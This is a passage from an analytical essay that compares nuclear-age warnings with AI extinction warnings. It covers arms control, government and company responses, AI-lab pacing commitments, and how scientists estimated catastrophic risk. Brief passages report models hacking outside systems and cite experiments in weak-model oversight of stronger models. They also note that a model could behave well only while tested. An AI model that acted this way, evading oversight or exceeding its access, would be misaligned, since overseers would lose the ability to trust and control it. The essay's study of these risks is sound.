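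Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal for the failure to extend the treaty. Its researchers doubt that governments can adapt the Cold War model, which two superpowers designed, to include a third. China has little reason to accept equal limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

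The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted, and announced no steps towards limiting their arsenals. There was one small sign of movement in Xi's statement before the meeting, where he did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries must first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

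Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The last obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

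Negotiators had already weakened the document they could not agree on. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what they cut from the first draft, including calls for a successor to New START and for keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Two months later, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that the nuclear powers begin with a formal commitment to human control over any decision to use the weapons. The nuclear powers have not yet held sustained talks on how to put that into practice.

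## How governments and companies have answered the AI warnings

Governments responded to the 2023 extinction statement much faster than they had to Szilard. Within five months, the British prime minister had quoted it in a speech and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety. The United States abandoned much of that work in January 2025, and when the warnings intensified in 2026, it asked AI companies to regulate themselves. Unlike the atomic scientists, the companies can also slow down without anyone's permission. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down by six weeks.

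### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023, six days before the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Their joint statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the Center's statement in full, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already quoted it to the European Parliament in September.

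The warnings helped cause the British response, although Sunak heard them in private before the public did. The evidence of their influence is clearer than politicians usually leave.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The United States and China both signed the *Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which says that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not mention extinction, and it commits the signers to little beyond studying the risks together and meeting again. The more lasting result was the AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States each set up to test advanced models. This is close to the early preparation that Hendrycks had wanted.

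President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model then in public use was known to have passed that threshold, so the rule was aimed at future systems. Most of the order dealt with other matters, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs.

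The extinction statement probably contributed less to Biden's order than to Sunak's summit. The White House had called in the heads of the AI companies on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement, and its officials had been writing about AI policy since 2022. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about. The order mostly just coincided with the warnings, though they made its provisions on very large models easier to justify.

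### The repeal and the Paris summit

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, whose French hosts had dropped the word "safety" from the name. Vice-President JD Vance told them that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Sacks later used this regulatory capture argument against Anthropic.

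About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text didn't address national security enough, so only the American refusal counts as a rejection of the 2023 approach. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

The new administration heard the warning and overrode it, but some of the technical work survived under other names. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a plan to speed up innovation by removing regulations. The plan also gives priority to testing models, understanding how they work inside, and preventing biological attacks. A government can want all of this for national security without believing that AI might kill everyone.

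California went further than the federal government. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes, after OpenAI and much of the industry had opposed it. A year later he signed a milder law, supported by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

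Amodei has explained why the companies asked for so little in these years. He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible." He thought the politics had changed in 2026, after three years of warnings, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the danger of AI-assisted hacking undeniable.

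### The Manhattan Project as an argument for racing

People who wanted faster AI development also used the nuclear analogy. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a Manhattan Project for AI at the top of its list of recommendations. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the work its highest priority for supplies. The goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme.

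Chris Wright, the energy secretary, used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project had enriched its uranium. He said the United States had to win the AI race as it had won the first. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and government data for scientific research. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

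The commission and Wright were interested in power over China and were not responding mainly to warnings of extinction. But some people who fear superintelligence have reached a similar conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, that controlling it was an unsolved problem, and that the US government would have to take charge of building it before China did.

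The argument for racing was strongest in 1939, when the refugees wanted a bomb to deter Hitler. A bomb is mainly dangerous to the people it is aimed at, so the country that builds one first gains some protection. A misaligned superintelligence would also endanger its builders, and building it first would not protect them.

Racing can still make sense if losing the race would be bad enough. Suppose that racing carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe and going slowly a 10% chance, but that going slowly also gives a rival a 50% chance of winning. (These figures are made up, and they leave out the chance that the rival's AI causes the catastrophe.) Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1 and the rival's victory as a loss of *L*. Racing is then the better choice only if

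0.2 < 0.1 + 0.5 × *L*

which means that *L* must be greater than 0.2. Someone who wants to race must think a rival's victory at least a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. That is easy to believe if the catastrophe is a wave of cyberattacks, and much harder if it is the death of everyone, including the winners. The estimate of the rival's chances matters as well, as the race against a faltering German programme showed.

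### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

Trump responded to Amodei's September essay on pacing the day after it came out, when reporters at his golf course in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He said "we could put guardrails", but he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". His administration had set up a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, though companies still did not know exactly how it would work.

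On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all signed. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

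The September warnings and a run of security failures at the AI companies led to the accord, whose outside evaluators resemble the ones in Amodei's plan. But Amodei had also asked governments to help set limits on the rate of progress. Trump accepted only the part of the warning that required nothing of the government, and the accord leaves the companies in charge of themselves.

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The term now covers ordinary chatbots in official American usage. This could cause practical problems, because a proposal to ban superintelligence, such as the Future of Life Institute's in 2025, now sounds like a proposal to ban all AI.

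Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He had just hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit, and the two governments had agreed on one small measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline helps after something has gone wrong and doesn't require either country to slow down.

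Congress was more receptive, but it had not passed a law by the end of November. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a federal safety bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Many of the lawmakers about to take control of Congress campaigned against data centres, which house the computers that AI companies need. In 1969, people in suburbs near planned missile sites helped turn Americans against missile defence. Similarly, data centres near voters' homes may now be doing more than the fear of extinction to turn them against AI.

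In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

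Nobody outside the party can say whether the American warnings prompted the essay. The same view could have come from the Hugging Face break-in or from China's own research. The essay could also have had a diplomatic purpose, since a country behind in the race gains from any agreement that restrains the leader. Soviet officials publicised nuclear winter abroad while their own arsenal kept growing, so the essay is weak evidence of what China would give up. But its publication in the party's own journal counts against any American claim that Beijing doesn't take the danger seriously.

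### What the companies promised and what they did

An executive can easily warn of danger, so what the company gives up is a better test of sincerity. Four chief executives endorsed pacing in September, and their companies' conduct has differed a good deal since then.

| Company | Promise in September | Conduct since | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To give outside evaluators an employee's access | Began working with evaluators, delayed its next training run and paused some releases | At least six weeks, some late launches, and more than 100 staff moved to safety work |
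| OpenAI | To do the same and to pace development | Put off selling shares to the public, and released GPT-6.2 Astra | Later access to public investors |
| SpaceXAI | Nothing specific | Signed the White House accord | None evident |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Signed the accord through Google | None evident |

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's conduct comes from Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described several steps the company had taken and proposed a federal law based on the same principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's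 alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei presents this waiting period as an experiment and a first step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Two weeks is very little time to find a hidden flaw in a new model, but the rule does interrupt the feedback loop that worries him most, in which each model is immediately used to develop the next.

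Amodei says that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In September it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which is roughly 1.6 points in six weeks (14 × 6 ÷ 52). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, beat the previous record by 5 points, about three times that amount. But on 17 November Epoch found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable. Fable's lead had lasted about a week, so a six-week delay could hurt Anthropic commercially even though it does little to slow AI as a whole.

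In November Anthropic delayed its own work without waiting for anyone else, which went further than its position in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described that proposal as short on specifics and loosely modeled on Cold War missile treaties. Amodei still thinks halting development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

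Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Its prospectus, which describes the company to investors, warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, and Anthropic might have faced lawsuits if it had left the warning out, so the warning is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship.

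Karpf had said in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public, and he turned out to be right. Amodei's defence is that if Anthropic succeeds commercially while taking precautions, its rivals will copy them to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

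Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports pacing, isn't persuaded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and that its rivals join both races. That is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate, and he thinks they are. Amodei also concedes that the method still partly works for a company in second place, which weakens the case for staying first.

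In October Politico published a leaked draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Karpf had predicted this behaviour.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a different account, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's older proposals written as a bill, and that the ideas in the pacing essay were too new for Anthropic to know whether they could become law. Mowshowitz replied that offering such a weak starting point as late as September was a bad sign in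 itself. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

Amodei asked for more in the principles he published six weeks later. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and he wants the law to require testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. These terms would be costly for Anthropic and don't look like an attempt to escape regulation. It is hard to tell whether the company had always intended to ask for them or did so because of the backlash.

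OpenAI's Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that the company would have them too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. In late September he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

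Public shareholders can press a company to grow quickly, so postponing the sale could give OpenAI more freedom to slow down. The delay may not cost OpenAI much money, though. Basu notes that the company was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising $30 billion would bring in more than a third of what Anthropic raised from the public. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems.

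OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after Altman endorsed pacing. His endorsement allowed for this. He wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will stay rapid, but that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures have real costs (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone. Anthropic named a month, so outsiders can check whether training starts before January.

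Altman's record on regulation also gives some reason for caution, because his positions have followed the political mood rather closely. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, under a president who opposed such rules, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 OpenAI again supported mandatory national safety requirements. He may have changed his mind for good reasons each time.

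Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan but did not commit their companies to any particular step. Constantin points out that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini model the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown from the start, but his company still signed the White House accord, which suggests that the accord requires little.

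Independent outside evaluators could make all these claims easier to check. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group Amodei gave as an example. Writing the evaluators' role into law, as Amodei now proposes, would answer much of that objection. Until then, the companies decide which evaluators get access and for how long. Karpf also reports that Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

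Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence so far that at least one executive means what he says, since the company has lost time and moved valuable staff. The evidence is still modest, because protecting a model's weights from thieves is also good for business, and the company gave up only six weeks in what Amodei calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

### People who left

The resignations are harder to explain as self-interest. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested in early November, shortly before the company's stock began trading. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

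When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After reporters revealed the policy, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take anyone's shares.

A resignation shows only that the person believes the warning, which may still be wrong. The most worried employees are also the most likely to leave, so those who resign are not typical of the staff. They may also go on to work for a competing AI company. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

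Bengio argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) that people like Leike should leave the industry altogether. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy instead needs safety-minded people to work for the most careful company and to say why they chose it. If people followed Bengio's advice, the companies would lose some of their ability to present themselves as responsible, but they would also lose the people best placed to find a flaw in a model before its release. Which loss is larger probably depends on whether managers listen to those people, and the accounts of Robinson and Coxon suggest that they often don't.

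### Owners and employees

AI executives are much freer to speak than the atomic scientists were in 1945, when an army general could keep the Chicago petition from the president. Amodei could publish his warning on his own website.

AI executives also have the power to act on their warnings. Amodei, for example, can postpone a training run. Szilard couldn't have stopped the bomb by refusing to work on it, because the government owned the laboratories and the uranium and could replace him. Scientists who objected could leave, as Rotblat did, but the project continued. It is therefore fair to judge Amodei by his conduct in a way that would have been unfair to Szilard. Amodei also profits from the technology he warns about, while the scientists earned salaries whether or not anyone used the bomb.

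AI company employees are in a position more like the Chicago scientists'. They know things the public doesn't, and they can't decide what happens to their work. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies responsible. They asked for protection if they spoke publicly after other channels had failed. Their secrecy is commercial, so they can't be imprisoned as spies for breaking it, but it still keeps people who see the danger from warning those who could regulate it.

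The executives could lose some of their freedom if the government came to treat AI as it treated the bomb. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds that Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. A real Manhattan Project for AI would extend such arrangements to whole laboratories. People there would then need the government's permission to publish a warning, as Szilard did.

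## How well scientists have estimated catastrophic risks

Scientists estimated one extinction risk well because they could calculate whether it was physically possible. They were much worse at guessing what governments would do with nuclear weapons. The AI warnings depend on both kinds of estimate, and nobody can yet calculate whether AI could physically cause extinction.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

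In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work, and Teller warned them that it might set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb's heat started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it would spread across the planet. Oppenheimer went to discuss the danger with Compton, who later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

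Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the physics. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it:

1. Nitrogen nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide extremely fast, which requires an extremely high temperature.
2. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy for single particles). Fast fragments carry this energy and heat the nuclei around them.
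3. The nuclei pass some of the heat to electrons, which give off X-rays.
4. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air.

Hans Bethe estimated during World War II that an atomic bomb would not make the air nearly hot or dense enough to ignite. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he relied on theory.

In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test (Trinity), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued in a secret report that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse. They then calculated a "safety factor", the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. Above 1, the reaction dies out. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but it was still about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, and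 bombs of the time heated the air to only a few million degrees. So the reaction would die out even under the worst assumptions.

The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) compares this to the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI called the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and also asked for more research. In both cases, he argues, the people in charge went ahead anyway. He wrongly places the 1946 report before Trinity, but he is right that the physicists still had some doubts when they tested the bomb. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further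 from known facts.

Shortly before the first atomic bomb test, a colleague asked Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, to check the arithmetic on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but said he couldn't vouch for the formulas, since nobody had done experiments at those energies. A friend told him not to worry, because "no one will ever blame you".

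Experiments later supported the physicists. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure these reactions, without telling the young scientists who used it what the measurements were for. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

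The 1954 Castle Bravo test, which opens Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. An error that large would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, but it was far smaller than the difference between a few million degrees and 100 billion. The conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was therefore safe even if some of the physics was wrong.

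### The "three in a million" figure

In the novelist Pearl Buck's account of her 1959 interview with Compton, three in a million was the largest chance of igniting the atmosphere that he would accept, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. The interview is the source for popular accounts, which often say that Compton put the chance at about three in a million. Inside Science also gives three in a million, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

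In March 1946, Bethe wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the public's concern about a nuclear explosion igniting the air or sea was "very well taken" and deserved detailed study (Bethe 1946). According to Time, he told a Senate committee that such an ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but he later said it was impossible.

Compton could not have gotten either number from the physicists' method. It gives a ratio of losses to gains, and if that ratio is always above 1, the chance of ignition is zero as long as the physics is right. A figure like three in a million could only be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which the 1946 report doesn't estimate. The figure probably reflects how confident Compton felt.

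Compton's limit of three in a million was not obviously low enough either. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths (0.000003 × 2.3 billion). The limit might have been reasonable for a country that thought it was racing Hitler to the bomb, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

### A similar number for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control before they build superintelligence. He and three of his students call this probability the "Compton constant". "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He hopes that if several companies calculated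 the number and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

Tegmark's own estimate is 90%. His team had weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in simple games, measured how often the oversight failed, and extrapolated to much larger gaps in ability. This is more systematic than guessing, but the estimate's accuracy depends on whether the games resemble real attempts to control a superintelligence and whether developers would rely on that kind of oversight alone.

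Other researchers don't accept 90%, or any other figure, as the result of a calculation, because AI has nothing like the physics that Bethe used. He knew which reaction to fear, how much energy it could release and how the energy would escape. Nobody has a theory that predicts what aims a model will acquire in training or what it will do with abilities that no earlier model had. Bethe could also make every uncertain assumption as bad as possible and still get a safe answer, whereas doing the same for superintelligence gives the answer that everyone dies.

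Testing doesn't fill the gap either. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. He also notes that a clever enough model could behave well only during testing, a risk that doesn't exist with nitrogen.

Even with a reliable estimate, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI as a whole, because AI might also save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵).

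### Forecasts that rested on judgement

The atomic scientists predicted fairly well what countries could build. Bush and Conant were off by only about a year on the first Soviet bomb, although Groves was off by much more. Oppenheimer's committee was right that a hydrogen bomb was likely within five years.

Predicting how governments would behave was much harder. In December 1960, C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, told a meeting of American scientists that unless governments restricted nuclear weapons, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this "not a risk but a certainty". He also expected China and several other countries to have stocks of bombs within six years. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but the others did not follow, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in war.

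In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested nuclear weapons and Israel probably had them too. Nine countries have them today.

Both men were trying to prevent what they predicted. Snow's forecast applied only if governments failed to restrict the weapons, and Kennedy was arguing for a test ban. They could therefore say that people listened and so prevented the disasters. But anyone whose prediction of disaster failed could say the same, and if that were enough, no such prediction could ever be proved wrong. A warning deserves credit only if there is evidence that someone acted differently because of the danger it described.

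There is some evidence that Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation didn't come true partly because governments acted to prevent it. Sweden worked on a bomb but gave it up in the 1960s, Taiwan and South Korea stopped their programmes under American pressure, and most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials pushed for all this because they shared Kennedy's fear. But he probably also overestimated how many countries wanted nuclear weapons, since many that could have built them never tried.

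Snow's prediction is harder to defend. Strictly speaking, his condition wasn't met, because governments agreed to the partial test ban in 1963. But the ban left the arms race he was worried about almost untouched, and the bombs still didn't go off. His mistake was to call the outcome certain. If he had said there was a serious chance of nuclear war within ten years, nothing that has happened since would show he was wrong.

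### Near misses

Snow would have a better case if nuclear war nearly happened. Several incidents came close enough to worry the people involved:

- **January 1961.** Four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.
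- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other crew members remembered it differently.
- **November 1979.** American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing.
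- **September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

These incidents show several ways a nuclear explosion or a war could have started by mistake, but not how likely that was. In each case a switch, a second sensor or a sensible officer stopped the sequence, which can be read as luck or as evidence that the safeguards worked. Even if Petrov had reported the warning as real, his superiors would still have had to believe it and choose to retaliate.

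### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

A simple calculation gives a better idea of which forecasts the record can rule out. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. If that chance is *p*, the probability of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *p*, and the probability of getting through all 77 years to 2026 is

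(1 − *p*)⁷⁷

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance per decade | Probability of 77 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 93% |
| 1% | about 10% | 46% |
| 3% | 26% | about 10% |
| 21% | 90% | about 1 in 50 million |

The last row is roughly what Snow believed, and 77 years of peace are enough to reject it. At 3% a year, humanity would have been lucky, though not incredibly so. At 1% a year, the chance of that much peace would have been about even.

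A chance of 1% a year is close to 10% a decade, which is about the figure Hubinger gives for AI killing all humans. Dismissing his estimate because Snow's bombs never went off treats a 10% chance as a certainty, when a danger of that size can easily go 77 years without causing a disaster. The calculation doesn't support Hubinger's number either. But a safe next decade wouldn't prove it wrong, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

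The calculation wrongly assumes that every year is equally dangerous and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war during the missile crisis was between one in three and even. A one-in-three chance in a single year is about equal to the total chance over 40 years at 1% a year. The record is therefore much better evidence of the total danger since 1949 than of the danger in any particular year, and it is weak evidence of the danger in 2026, when most of the old treaties are no longer in force.

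Near misses provide a rough check. If, for illustration, there had been five serious ones, each with a 5% chance of becoming a war, the total risk would have been 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), or about 0.3% a year. For the risk to reach 1% a year, each would have needed about a one in seven chance. People who have studied the incidents could reasonably choose either 5% or one in seven.

The same reasoning works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to notice it. If extinction had a 1% chance of happening each year on 100 planets and couldn't happen on another 100, about 46 of the dangerous planets and all of the safe ones would still have people after 77 years. Survivors on both kinds of planet would see the same record of 77 years without extinction. Some philosophers say they should conclude that their planet is about twice as likely to be safe as dangerous, because more safe planets survive.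 Others say the record is no evidence either way, because nobody could have observed anything else.

Nuclear war mostly avoids this problem, since even severe estimates of nuclear winter include survivors who would remember the war. There is hardly any record for AI, and the people giving the warnings expect the danger to grow as the systems improve.

### Whether the three risks are of similar size

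The 2023 extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. The best-known attempt to rank them is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

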